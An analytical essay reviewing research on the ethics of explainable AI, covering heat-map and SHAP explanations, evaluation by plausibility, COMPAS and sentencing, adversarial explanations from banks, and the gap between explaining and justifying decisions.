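A review by Nauta and colleagues (2023) of 312 papers that each proposed an XAI technique found that the three most common forms of explanation all belonged to the feature attribution family. A heat map of this kind works well on a photograph of a bee, where anyone can see that the coloured patch covers the legs. Jin and colleagues showed similar maps to neurosurgeons, laid over brain scans that an AI system had used to grade tumours. One surgeon compared the experience to asking which part of a car makes it move and being shown the dashboard, with a little red on the accelerator and a little on various buttons. The surgeon wondered whether the red marked dead tissue at the centre of the tumour, an important sign in grading, but the map had left an area with more dead tissue uncoloured. A heat map is enough only if the viewer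 can guess why an area is marked, yet researchers still develop these methods largely on pictures of everyday objects.

The third and most troubling case is evaluation. A third of the 312 papers reported neither a quantitative test nor a user study. When researchers did evaluate explanations, they most often used plausibility, meaning how well an explanation matches what people already think should matter, which appeared in 62 of 181 papers. Jin and colleagues used it in their own first XAI project because everyone else did. Then a neurosurgeon told them he was satisfied with an explanation and could trust the accompanying prediction, which was wrong.

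Some researchers now regard it as both unscientific and unethical to judge explanation methods by how plausible their explanations seem. An explanation is valuable partly because it can expose a fault in the model. Judging methods by plausibility rewards them for making bad predictions look good, much like paying auditors for favourable reports.

The last case concerns the common belief that making AI more explainable makes it perform worse. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded tumours from scans alone, with an AI system's predictions, and with both predictions and explanations. Their accuracy was 0.83 with scans alone and 0.88 with the predictions, whether or not explanations were added. The system's own accuracy was also 0.88, so someone could conclude that neither the explanations nor even the surgeons are useful.

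Jin and colleagues found that the surgeons had moved towards the system's answer whether or not it was right. After seeing an explanation, they were as likely to change a decision wrongly as correctly, so the explanations hadn't helped them judge when to rely on the system. The researchers then proved that, in classification tasks, a person helped only by a black box's predictions can never be more accurate than both the person alone and the system alone. Explanations that reliably reveal likely errors make it possible to outperform both. On this account, the supposed trade-off comes from using explanations for the wrong purpose.

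The counts cover work from well beyond one laboratory, and they show that many researchers treated the questions of who needs an explanation and whether it helps them as secondary to producing a new method. They don't show that these researchers thought they had solved an ethical problem, and two-thirds of the papers included some kind of test. The other cases come largely from one group's work with neurosurgeons, who are unusual users because they have the authority to ignore the system. The patients whose tumours they grade hardly appear in that work.

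The cases also don't fit well with the conclusion that mathematics is the problem. Jin and colleagues found the fault by talking to doctors, but part of their remedy is technical. They propose a different criterion for judging explanations and a different goal for designing them, and they support the goal with a theorem.

### Power as the diagnosis

In all four cases, practice departs from the ethical purpose by favouring what suits technical people over what users need. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign of power, which they define as the capacity to have an effect despite opposition. They attribute it to the "paths of least resistance" that a research community lays out for its members, rather than to any individual. A newcomer who tests a method on everyday photographs and measures plausibility can publish sooner than one who spends a year recruiting neurosurgeons, so most newcomers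 do the former without being told to.

Researchers' habits of thought then make the easy approach seem like the only one. They design for a "general" user who resembles themselves. They treat solving a simplified problem as solving the real one, and they discount what people outside the field know, a practice philosophers call epistemic injustice.

Jin and colleagues classify explainability techniques, along with those for fairness and privacy, as technological fixes that may relieve the symptoms of a problem without removing its cause. They recommend asking "for whom?" and "who can be put at risk?" at every important design choice and in ethics reviews. They compare ethics to a car's brakes, which nobody regards as a sacrifice of engine power. They also want researchers to give a method's limitations as much attention as its performance, and to join with affected communities to put pressure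 on those who now set the agenda.

The mechanism is believable, and Jin and colleagues' admission that they followed a bad convention themselves is good evidence for it. But convenience alone would produce much the same pattern, because a neurosurgeon's time costs money and photographs are free. Jin and colleagues could answer that power decides what counts as affordable. That may be true, but it makes the diagnosis hard to test, since almost any tendency that suits engineers would confirm it. The case for power as the cause would be much stronger if laboratories funded by patients' groups or regulators chose different audiences and tests from those funded by technology companies.

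### The turn to social science

Defenders of XAI can reply that critics are describing the field as it used to be. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg complained in 2017 that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves, and in 2019 Miller published a long review of social science research on how people explain things to each other. *Mind the Gap!* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) describes how the field responded to these findings.

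Researchers enthusiastically took up the social science finding that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, which helped to make counterfactual explanations popular. Keenan and Sokol mention other attractions of counterfactuals, including their fit with legal requirements and the availability of procedures for generating them. Researchers mostly neglected the finding that people expect an explanation to be a conversation in which they can ask questions. This uneven uptake is some of the best evidence that the field treats ethical problems as technical ones. Researchers took from social science what they could turn into an optimisation problem, the search for the smallest change that would alter an outcome, and left most of the rest. There are exceptions, such as systems that let people adjust which counterfactuals they receive. Researchers have also developed formal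 models of explanatory dialogue, but these have proved hard to build into practical tools.

Work that starts from the needs of the person receiving the explanation is usually called "human-centred XAI". Ehsan and colleagues (2023) connected XAI with the "sociotechnical gap", which Ackerman described in 2000 as the distance between what people need a system to support in social life and what engineers know how to support. Accepting that XAI has such a gap means accepting that better algorithms won't be enough.

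Keenan and Sokol, a legal scholar and a computer scientist, use the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory to understand the gap. For Luhmann, society consists of communication, which modern society divides into systems such as law, science and the economy. Lawyers sort events into legal and illegal, and scientists sort claims into true and false. Information can't simply pass from one system to another, because the same event means something different in each. Some arrangements still connect the systems. A contract, for instance, is a binding obligation in law and a payment in the economy.

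The bank's lawyers may see the SHAP chart for a refused loan as proof of compliance, while a statistician may see it as a description of a model and the applicant as a reason to try another lender. No single chart can be the best explanation for all of them. Keenan and Sokol therefore want explanations that people can question. They think communication can succeed without perfect understanding, as long as the recipient can accept or reject the information with enough confidence.

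This is much less crude than the view critics attribute to the field. But Keenan and Sokol also write that the ultimate aim of XAI is to permit the use of automated systems in complex settings by making them comprehensible, and they value Luhmann's theory as a way to translate social science into technical requirements. That aim treats the applicant's understanding as a means of getting the system used, and an applicant who rejects the information is still bound by the decision.

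Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, take a position closer to that of the critics. They object to treating explanation as a technical remedy for opacity, and warn that institutions often tell people enough to make them comply but too little to let them object. They propose that designers ask who needs an explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. The audience may be a developer, an operator such as a doctor or banker, a validator such as an auditor, or a subject such as a patient or customer. Deciding what to cover includes choosing whether to explain one decision or the whole model, and the format can range from numbers to interactive tools.

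They then work through an example set in an imaginary hospital. A model estimates the risk that a patient with chronic heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days, and a clinician needs to understand its warnings. The hospital has little money for explanation tools. The designers choose SHAP and display its values as a ranked bar chart.

Dhar and colleagues add an ethical reflection to each step. They note that designing for the clinician risks excluding the patient. If earlier hospital stays and access to medication reflect poverty, the chart may present inequality as a neutral finding. An explanation of one prediction may also be of little use to an auditor. These are good points, similar to those raised by the American health software, but none of them changes the design, and the team ends up with the bar chart a technocrat would have chosen. Their own guidance lists methods like SHAP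 as best suited to developers and validators, and counterfactuals as suited to operators such as clinicians, so the chart isn't even the obvious choice by that guidance.

The thought experiment begins with a model that already performs well and that the hospital has decided to use. Asking who, what and how doesn't lead anyone to ask whether the hospital should use it. The hospital is only hypothetical, though, and Dhar and colleagues describe their guidance as a starting point.

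The turn to social science answers part of the charge. XAI researchers have argued in print for years that opacity is not the only problem and computing is not the only cure, so the opposite view cannot be attributed to the field as a whole. A narrower claim survives, which is that much of this work changes who receives an explanation and in what form but still assumes that a better explanation is the right response. The refused applicant may get to ask follow-up questions about the score but still have nobody to talk to about the scoring system itself. Defenders could refute the narrower claim with examples of human-centred projects that led a bank to drop an input, change its target or abandon a model. The field has room for such work. Alpsancar and colleagues, for instance, begin by asking when an explanation is ethically obligatory, which comes before any question about its form.

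### Choosing explanations by how people react

Human-centred researchers often choose between explanations by testing them on people. John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, argues that this can make matters worse. A company that selects the explanation customers respond to best will tend to select one that hides wrongdoing, even if nobody intends it, because customers who notice wrongdoing complain. John-Mathews wants tests to also measure "denunciatory power", an explanation's capacity to reveal an unethical decision to the person who receives it.

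The experiment took place in June 2020 with 800 people from a consumer panel, divided into eight groups of 100. Everyone imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. For four groups, the algorithm used gender, and the imaginary applicant had the characteristics of a real woman in a German credit dataset whom the algorithm would have accepted if she had been a man. For the other four, the algorithm did not use gender. In each set of four, one group received no explanation, one saw the points table of a simple scoring system, one saw a chart of Shapley values, and one received two counterfactuals about the size and length of the loan. Participants then rated the decision's fairness and their trust in it, said whether they wanted to contest it, and could add a comment. The table gives the share who wrote a negative comment.

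| Explanation | Algorithm used gender | Algorithm did not use gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | not reported |
| Points table | 51% | 35% |
| Shapley chart | 55% | 44% |
| Counterfactuals | 38% | 39% |

John-Mathews concludes that only the Shapley chart had significant denunciatory power. With that chart, average ratings of both fairness and trust were 3.3 when the algorithm used gender and 3.7 when it didn't. The conclusion understates the effect of the points table, which produced a clear difference in negative comments (p = 0.02; chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty). With counterfactuals, people reacted similarly whether or not the decision was sexist. Those who faced the sexist decision also criticised it less often with counterfactuals than with no explanation at all, so a bank that wanted fewer complaints would choose counterfactuals.

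The two counterfactual groups in that experiment received exactly the same explanation, because John-Mathews included only facts that an applicant can change. A counterfactual about gender ("a man with your record would have got this loan") would probably have been the most damning explanation. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of this rule than about counterfactuals in general. The same rule, though considerate, would hide the postcode from the bank's applicant. The comparison with no explanation was statistically significant for only one of the four measures. The points table was also flawed, because the worked total beneath it left out the points for gender. No bank took part, so the claim that companies would choose the least damning explanation is an inference from their incentives, though a fairly safe one. Researchers who reward plausibility make a similar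 mistake without any commercial motive.

The experiment also matters for the strong version of the charge, because the Shapley chart drew no more negative comments about the sexist decision than giving no explanation did. At best, the explanations tested left this criticism unchanged.

A company could add denunciatory power to its tests, but John-Mathews found that this power depends on the reader. Across the points table and the Shapley chart combined, using gender raised negative comments from 46% to 62% among people with higher education. Among people without it, the rise from 31% to 40% was not statistically significant. Women reacted more strongly than men. John-Mathews objects that whether an explanation exposes discrimination shouldn't depend on the reader's education.

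John-Mathews sees two ways forward. Regulators could fix a definition of interpretability and have auditors examine systems without relying on customers' reactions. Or companies could plant a known injustice in their tests and check that many different kinds of people notice it. John-Mathews presents these as opposites, but a regulator could easily require the second. Planting injustices would work best for wrongs that designers know how to plant, such as the use of a gender variable. It would be much less likely to catch a mistake nobody had thought of, like predicting a patient's costs instead of their needs.

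### Between faith in technology and rejection of it

Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, think that enthusiasts and critics have both drifted into extremes. They use "sociotechnical dogmatism" for the belief that better technology will solve society's problems, and "sociotechnical skepticism" for narratives that constantly emphasise harm and, in the strongest versions, deny that there are shared facts or values by which to judge a technology. They add that few people hold either view in full. Their alternative is "sociotechnical pragmatism", which draws on the American philosophers Charles Peirce, William James and John Dewey. A pragmatist judges a system by what it does in a particular setting, compared with the available alternatives.

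Some writers discuss the objection that mathematics makes social questions seem falsely neutral, though in connection with fairness rather than explanation. They reply that a society that refuses to measure unfairness leaves decisions to the institutions whose biased records caused the complaint. The case of the American health software supports this reply, because researchers exposed its bias by measuring it. The same writers quote the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who point out that anyone who chooses a model has decided how much unfairness to accept in return for accuracy, even if they never state the amount.

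Watson and colleagues recommend first asking who wants an explanation and why. A patient may be better served by a simple account than by the technical one a doctor needs. They say people should be able to ask follow-up questions, with SHAP as one tool among several, and to choose how much accuracy they will give up for simplicity. Explanations of the model should also be accompanied by explanations of social structures. Experiments would then be needed to find out whether a given method helps people understand a model.

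They criticise technology companies for polished toolkits that encourage people to believe they can understand any model. They also disagree with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong because a perfectly faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. They reply that maps are imperfect too, and people still find their way with them. In their best example, climate researchers applied post-hoc methods to a model that forecasts Arctic sea ice. The results pointed to an overlooked feedback between the ice and the atmosphere, which many climate models now include.

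A critic can reasonably object that this leaves out the refused applicant. Watson and colleagues list three purposes of XAI: auditing a model for problems such as unfair use of protected characteristics, checking that it relies on sensible evidence, and discovering new hypotheses. They then set auditing aside because it overlaps with fairness, and describe the remaining risks as mainly about knowledge. The applicant's complaint falls under auditing. Research on sea ice involves no person with a grievance, and nobody accuses climate scientists of reducing ethics to mathematics. The reply to Rudin doesn't answer the objection either, because, like Fleisher's defence of simplified explanations, it concerns only faithfulness.

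The recommendations also assume that someone will carry them out. An applicant can't choose between a simpler and a more accurate explanation unless the bank offers the choice. Watson and colleagues want the people affected to take part in such decisions, but they also consider it nonsensical, in pragmatist terms, to oppose the use of AI on principle. That excludes McQuillan from the discussion at the outset, because he objects to sorting people by numbers at all. Yet people do reject some methods on principle, and many would refuse to let a court use a confession obtained by torture, however accurate it was.

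Most objections to credit scoring are less absolute than that, and pragmatists can fairly ask the critics who raise them for a comparison. A critic who wants the bank to give up its model has to say how the bank should decide instead, and why the applicants it now refuses would be treated better by a loan officer.

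## What explanations do for institutions and for the people they decide about

The fourth premise is about the effect of the explanation. Critics say that the explanation helps the institution more than the applicant and, in the strong version of the charge, that it leaves the applicant worse off than no explanation would. Comparing the bank's model with a loan officer would show which of them treats applicants better, but not what effect the explanation has.

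Critics worry that explanations can let the officials who buy a program avoid ever having to defend it. Suppose a county buys a program that rates how likely defendants are to commit another crime, and nobody at the courthouse can follow its calculations. The supplier adds a post-hoc explanation to each score, a short list of factors headed by "prior arrests". A judge who has to give reasons for keeping someone in jail treats the list as a reason and repeats it in the ruling. If the defendant objects, the judge can point to the score, and the supplier can reply that the judge made the decision.

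Any of these steps could fail. The judge might ignore the list, or a defence lawyer might use it to show that one of the arrests was a clerical error. So the premise needs evidence of what judges and officials do with explanations, as well as a good account of why they might misuse them.

### COMPAS and the interpreter's trap

The usual example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), the tool behind the defendant data that Krishna and colleagues used. According to *Code is law*, judges in New York, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, California, Florida and other states receive its predictions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, calls COMPAS the most studied case in algorithmic fairness, largely because journalists showed in 2016 that it misclassified Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants.

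Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion* describes the sentencing of a defendant named Loomis. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail with probation. COMPAS, a program that scores people from 1 to 10 and counts 8 or more as high risk, then rated him a high risk for violence and for reoffending. The trial court referred to the score when it decided the sentence. How the program weighs its inputs is mostly a trade secret.

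Judges are free to reject such a score. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, which summarises a paper in the journal AI & Society, uses COMPAS to explain why they might follow it anyway. Following the score means relying on data that carry past discrimination, but a judge who departs from it relies on personal judgement, which looks weak beside a number that people call scientific. Either choice can be wrong. A judge who followed a high score can cite it in defence, while one who released a high-scoring defendant who then commits a crime has to answer alone for the release.

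On this account, a post-hoc explanation makes it even easier to follow the score, because it supplies a phrase such as "prior arrests" that fits neatly into a ruling. The paper calls the result "accountability washing".

The unequal risk to the judge is easy to believe, since a person who stays in jail can't prove that they would have committed no crime outside. It also gives judges a reason to prefer jail. *Code is law* reports that COMPAS predictions favour jailing over release, and argues that judges who act on them hand a normative decision to proprietary software. One such decision is how many harmless people a court should jail to prevent one crime, which a list of one defendant's risk factors doesn't cover. The same paper found that a correction could remove most of the bias against defendants and raise overall accuracy, so researchers found and largely repaired this fault by calculation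 too.

"Prior arrests" can also be a true explanation but of little use to the defendant. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* points out that racial profiling influences who gets arrested, and that nobody can change their record by behaving differently.

However, the interpreter's trap has clear limits as evidence for the premise. The paper describes itself as a "concept-generative" case study, meaning it uses COMPAS to develop an idea. Such a study can show how the trap would work, but not how many judges fall into it. The Loomis case doesn't supply the missing evidence, because the score's weights were secret, so if the court deferred to anything, it was to a number without an explanation.

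*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) observes, much as Campolo and Crawford did, that relatively inscrutable systems are particularly useful to officials who want to avoid responsibility. The strong version of the charge therefore needs evidence that explanations help these officials avoid responsibility even more. The article suggests, for a different purpose, that agencies could monitor how often each official overrides a system's recommendations, since an official who never does so probably isn't reviewing them. To look for the missing evidence, a court system that introduced explanations in some courthouses before others could compare override rates between them.

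Override rates matter to defendants too. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines RisCanvi, the tool Catalonia uses to assess prisoners before release, and cites research that found such assessments were most accurate when trained professionals could overrule the model. It also mentions reporting that, with other tools, record-keeping errors contributed to parole denials for people who had made substantial progress. An explanation that showed the mistaken entry could have helped those prisoners if someone had a duty to correct it.

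### When the explainer is the opponent

A judge may misuse an explanation without noticing, but a bank that writes one for a refused applicant has a more direct interest in its content. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) bases its argument on the difference between cooperative and adversarial contexts. In a cooperative context, such as debugging or scientific research, the person who gives the explanation and the person who receives it want the same thing. In an adversarial context their interests conflict, as when an applicant wants grounds to contest a refusal and the bank wants to prevent any challenge.

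Conflicting interests would matter less if each decision had only one correct explanation, because any other explanation would be false. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its output. Because explanation methods disagree and each one has settings, the bank can pick a convenient explanation that is as defensible as the others. For a typical black-box model trained on a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. The bank could truthfully give an applicant the one that raises the fewest questions.

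Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* adds that people can also make a biased model's explanations look fair while its decisions remain biased.

Bordt and colleagues think that having an outside examiner check the explanations would make them redundant. To find out whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, the examiner has to be able to submit invented applicants and see what the model decides. But an examiner who can do that can test directly whether the model treats men and women differently, without the bank's explanations. Even with full access to the code and training data, the examiner has no correct explanation to compare the bank's with.

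People's trust in human explanations may not carry over to explanations from institutions. We tend to trust someone whose explanations have held up over time, and that person has a reason to be truthful because a lie would damage the relationship. An applicant who receives one letter from a bank has no such relationship with it.

This argument is strong for examiners but less convincing for applicants, who usually can't query the bank's model and may have to choose between the bank's explanation and none. Applicants can still hold the bank to a self-serving counterfactual. If the letter says that $200 more income would have been enough, they can reapply with $200 more. The interests of the bank and its applicants also overlap a little, since the bank loses money when it turns away people who would have repaid.

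Bordt and colleagues support their case with worked examples on standard datasets. The examples show that a bank has room to choose, but not how often banks do so. Bordt and colleagues also say they know of no research on whether interpretable models work better when the parties are opponents.

### The clerk who looks for a pattern

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) think post-hoc explanations are objectionable even if nobody chooses them to gain an advantage. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design", but add that they don't mean to treat an algorithm as a person who could be sincere.

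Their analogy is a prisoner who is refused parole and asks the judge's clerk why. The clerk doesn't know, so he looks for a pattern in the morning's decisions. Everyone paroled that morning had earned a GED, a high-school equivalency certificate, in prison. This prisoner hadn't, so the clerk gives that as the reason. But the judge may have released several people without a GED on another morning, and the clerk could have picked a different pattern, such as volunteering. If everyone released had happened to wear a blue T-shirt, the data would have supported that explanation just as well.

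Babic and Cohen call the clerk's answer a "moral sedative" because it placates the prisoner without giving the real reason. It can also waste people's effort, since a group that wanted to challenge the judge might campaign against the use of the GED, which was never the problem.

Another example is an imaginary law school that admits students with a neural network, based on test scores and college grades, and explains the decisions with a straight-line approximation. For an applicant with a test score of 175, the approximation gives a minimum grade average of about 3.0, but the network's actual minimum is 3.4. An applicant who relied on the explanation to plan a second application would be rejected again.

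Both examples show real dangers, but the clerk can only look at decisions the judge has already made, while LIME and SHAP can run the model again on altered inputs. This is like asking the judge what she would have decided if this prisoner had earned a GED. That question would have exposed the T-shirt explanation immediately. A counterfactual checked by rerunning the model is a true statement about the model, even if it is incomplete.

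Babic and Cohen also treat it as a sign of insincerity that two applicants can receive incompatible explanations. In the postcode model, though, a missed payment adds more to the score in one district than in another, so honest explanations to applicants from those districts should differ. The charge fits best when an institution presents an approximation for one applicant as the rule it applies to everyone, as the law school did.

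### Trust, confidence and accuracy

An experiment by Eiband and colleagues (2019) suggests that explanations can reassure people without informing them. Explanations that contained no real information produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) lists this experiment among the findings its defence has to address.

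If explanations lull people into trusting a system, the effect is usually small. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). They call this moderate, but it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, which can't show whether the system deserved it.

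To judge that, researchers have to compare people's confidence with their results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then an explanation of it. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence rose significantly after they saw the explanation, but their accuracy didn't. Critics would predict this pattern, but the reported statistics imply that the study had only about 27 participants.

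People may also hardly read the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out, so that the university could offer them help. Each of the 283 participants in the analysis made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, but in 44.8% of cases people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction.

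The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. They also found that people who took only a few seconds did no worse than people who took longer. More worryingly, participants spent a little over half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one as when it disagreed. An official whose prejudice matches a model's bias would look least closely at the explanations that ought to raise the alarm. The experiment didn't test this, but it follows from how participants spent their time.

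Specialists sometimes gain a little accuracy from explanations, though the neurosurgeons studied by Jin and colleagues didn't. Two studies of dermatologists had different results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), AI support raised accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding explanations made no significant difference among 116 clinicians. In a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with AI alone and 82.7% with explanations, a small effect (0.29 standard deviations). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

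Much of the other medical evidence is weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

### Can an explanation make decisions fairer?

Few experiments measure whether explanations lead people to treat groups more equally. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white. They granted or refused parole to candidates based on COMPAS records, and none had professional experience of such decisions. Each participant decided under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of how biased the AI was.

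For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the gap between Black and white candidates in wrongful refusals, meaning refusals of parole to people who would not have reoffended. The average gap was 39.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 19.8 when they had the AI, and 17.0 when they had both the AI and the chart. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, but the share of refusals that were correct rose from 45% to 63%.

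The study's design makes the apparent benefit of explanations in these figures hard to interpret. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. Among 8 candidates, only two of each race would not have reoffended, so one wrongful refusal is enough to create a gap of 50 points. The measure ignores which race did worse, so chance errors in opposite directions never cancel out. Someone who decided every case by coin toss would be unbiased but would still show a large gap, which would shrink as the number of decisions grew.

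| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured gap | Average gap from tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 39.6 | 37.5 |
| With AI recommendation | 16 | 19.8 | 27.3 |
| With recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 17.0 | 19.6 |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers made no significant difference. Judging by the coin-tossing figures, however, the unequal numbers could account for most of the improvement. The AI's recommendations may have narrowed the gap somewhat, since the researchers had balanced them between the races, but it is doubtful that the chart narrowed it further.

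The experiment also did not test whether people can detect bias, because it used no real model and took its bias figures from a random-number generator. The idea still deserves a better test, because the chart compared the model's performance across groups, which SHAP and LIME do not do. That kind of comparison exposed the bias in the American health software.

### Help without the model's own reasons

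Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations don't reproduce a model's reasoning, but say they can still be useful. Like Peters, they point out that people rely on human experts who can't fully reproduce their own reasoning either. They claim that these explanations benefit doctors in three ways.

Functional understanding means being able to predict how a system will behave without knowing its inner workings. In a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin, explanations made people better at predicting how changes to a model's inputs would affect its output. A doctor who can make such predictions can better judge how much weight to give the output.

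Explanations can also improve accuracy. Senoner and colleagues found in 2024 that radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which is what calibrated trust means. Hatherley and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations made people more likely to defer to a machine or made the results worse. They call for more research on when explanations help and suggest remedies, such as requiring doctors to record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

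Finally, an explanation can help doctors justify decisions they made with AI. Hatherley and colleagues would combine it with information about who built the system, how reliable it is and what its makers did to avoid bias. This benefit is very close to the harm described in the interpreter's trap, because in both cases a professional uses the explanation to defend a decision. The explanation helps the patient, rather than only protecting the doctor, if it would have led the doctor to decide differently had the AI been wrong. Senoner and colleagues found that explanations had this effect on their radiologists, but Jin and colleagues found no such benefit for neurosurgeons.

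The defence and the attack mostly concern different situations. Doctors and their patients usually both want the right diagnosis, and Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as partly cooperative. We can therefore infer little about a bank's letter explaining a decision from a radiologist's success with heat maps. But that success does refute the claim that an explanation has to copy the model's reasoning to be of any use.

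Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on whether people can check the output. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is right. An explanation might give researchers an idea about skin cancer to test, but Robbins sees no ethical need for it, because the biopsy already gives the doctor control. If a system picks the "best" candidate for a job, no test can confirm the choice. People can only evaluate the considerations behind it, so they most need an explanation here. Robbins thinks that post-hoc methods fail to provide one. Using such a method is like asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to any of its members. Even if the guess were right, it would only identify a criterion, and the hiring committee would still have to justify using it.

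Robbins goes too far in concluding that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value. The biopsy checks only the moles that the system flags, so a patient whose cancer it classifies as harmless may never have one. A heat map showing that the system relied on the wrong patch of skin could help that patient. Robbins also doubts that an explanation would reveal the use of race in a loan decision, because race would most likely not be an input and a model could use hidden substitutes for it. An explanation that shows no use of race is therefore not proof of fairness. But Robbins's conclusion, like Koskinen's, fails in the Dutch case, where an attribution could have exposed the use of citizenship.

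### The people on the receiving end

Nearly all of these experiments study people who use a system's output, such as doctors or volunteers acting as a parole board. They measure whether explanations help the user, but the premise is about the person who has the mole or is seeking the loan or parole. That person may benefit when the user becomes more accurate, but a refused applicant who thinks the bank's criteria are unfair gains nothing from a loan officer who applies them more accurately.

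The loan experiment by John-Mathews comes closer, though nobody in it had lost a loan. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes another study, in which non-experts found systems fairer and more trustworthy when the explanations were in the style of an audit or an external certificate than when they were simpler or more technical. That result fits either side of the argument, because people may sensibly trust a system more if an independent body has examined it, or they may just find official language soothing.

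A lender could settle much of this by sending explanations to a random half of the applicants it refuses and following both groups for a year. If the group given explanations complained less, even though independent reviewers found just as many wrongful refusals in it as in the other group, the explanations would have worked as the sedative that Babic and Cohen describe. If that group got more wrongful refusals overturned or succeeded more often when they reapplied, the explanations would have served the applicants, even if they also helped the lender.

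## The difference between explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose the applicants who received explanations in the lender's experiment understood them, reapplied and got their loans. They would know what the model had counted against them the first time, but not whether the lender had been right to count it. According to the fifth premise, institutions owe people an answer to that question and a say in the matter, and no calculation supplies either.

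Someone who asks "why did you refuse me?" may want an explanation of what produced the decision or a justification for it, so the two are easy to confuse.

### A refused rent supplement

A hypothetical city can pay a rent supplement to 400 households and receives 600 claims. A model estimates each household's chance of losing its home within a year, and the city pays the 400 with the highest scores. The lowest successful score is 0.35. A claimant who scored 0.31 asks why she gets nothing, and the city gives her an explanation that is faithful to the model and easy to understand. She has a low income and a high rent, but she has never paid late. If she had been two months behind, she would have scored 0.42 and received the supplement.

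She understands this completely, but she has paid on time only by skipping meals. She objects that the city helps people who fall into debt and refuses to help those who make sacrifices to avoid it, and more detail about the model would not answer that objection.

The city might have a good answer. It could tell her that the supplement exists to prevent evictions, that landlords rarely evict tenants who pay, and that money spent on her would leave another family homeless. She could dispute that purpose and reply that the city should relieve hardship whether or not it ends in eviction.

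A calculation could still support part of the city's case. Suppose a trial had shown that ranking households by score prevents 120 evictions a year and drawing lots prevents 80. Those figures would considerably strengthen the city's case if preventing evictions is the right aim, though they can't show that it is. So the premise is too strong if it means that calculation contributes nothing to a justification.

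A decision can also be right even if its explanation reflects badly on whoever made it. If a tired clerk refuses a claim without reading it, and the claimant turns out to own three flats, a full explanation of the refusal would embarrass the city but wouldn't show that the claimant deserved the money.

### How far post-hoc methods reach

Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, sorts explanations into five levels, from the way a system represents any case at all down to facts about a single case. At each level, people have to accept certain assumptions before the explanation will satisfy them. Applied to the rent supplement, the levels look like this:

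| Level | What it would explain | What the city would still have to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The model represents a household as a list of numbers, such as income and months of arrears | Ignoring whatever isn't on the list |
| Statistical and optimisation | Training chose the weights that gave the smallest total error on past households | Deciding one household's claim by what happened to others |
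| Correlational | Households without arrears tend to get low scores | Acting on that pattern |
| Causal | Which facts about the claimant lowered her score | The assumptions behind the causal analysis |
| Example-based | A similar household with two months of arrears got the supplement | The choice of past households in the data |

Existing methods work almost entirely on the lower three levels. LIME finds correlations between inputs and output, and counterfactuals count as examples. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) points out that most XAI methods give non-causal explanations, so even the causal level usually takes special techniques.

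The upper two levels concern choices that people made before anyone submitted a claim. Kasirzadeh's own example is Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Replacing staff is expensive, so the company may have defined a good employee as one who stays a long time. A post-hoc method could show Nora how her previous jobs affected her predicted length of stay, but it would not justify using that target, much as an attribution for the American health software would not have justified using cost.

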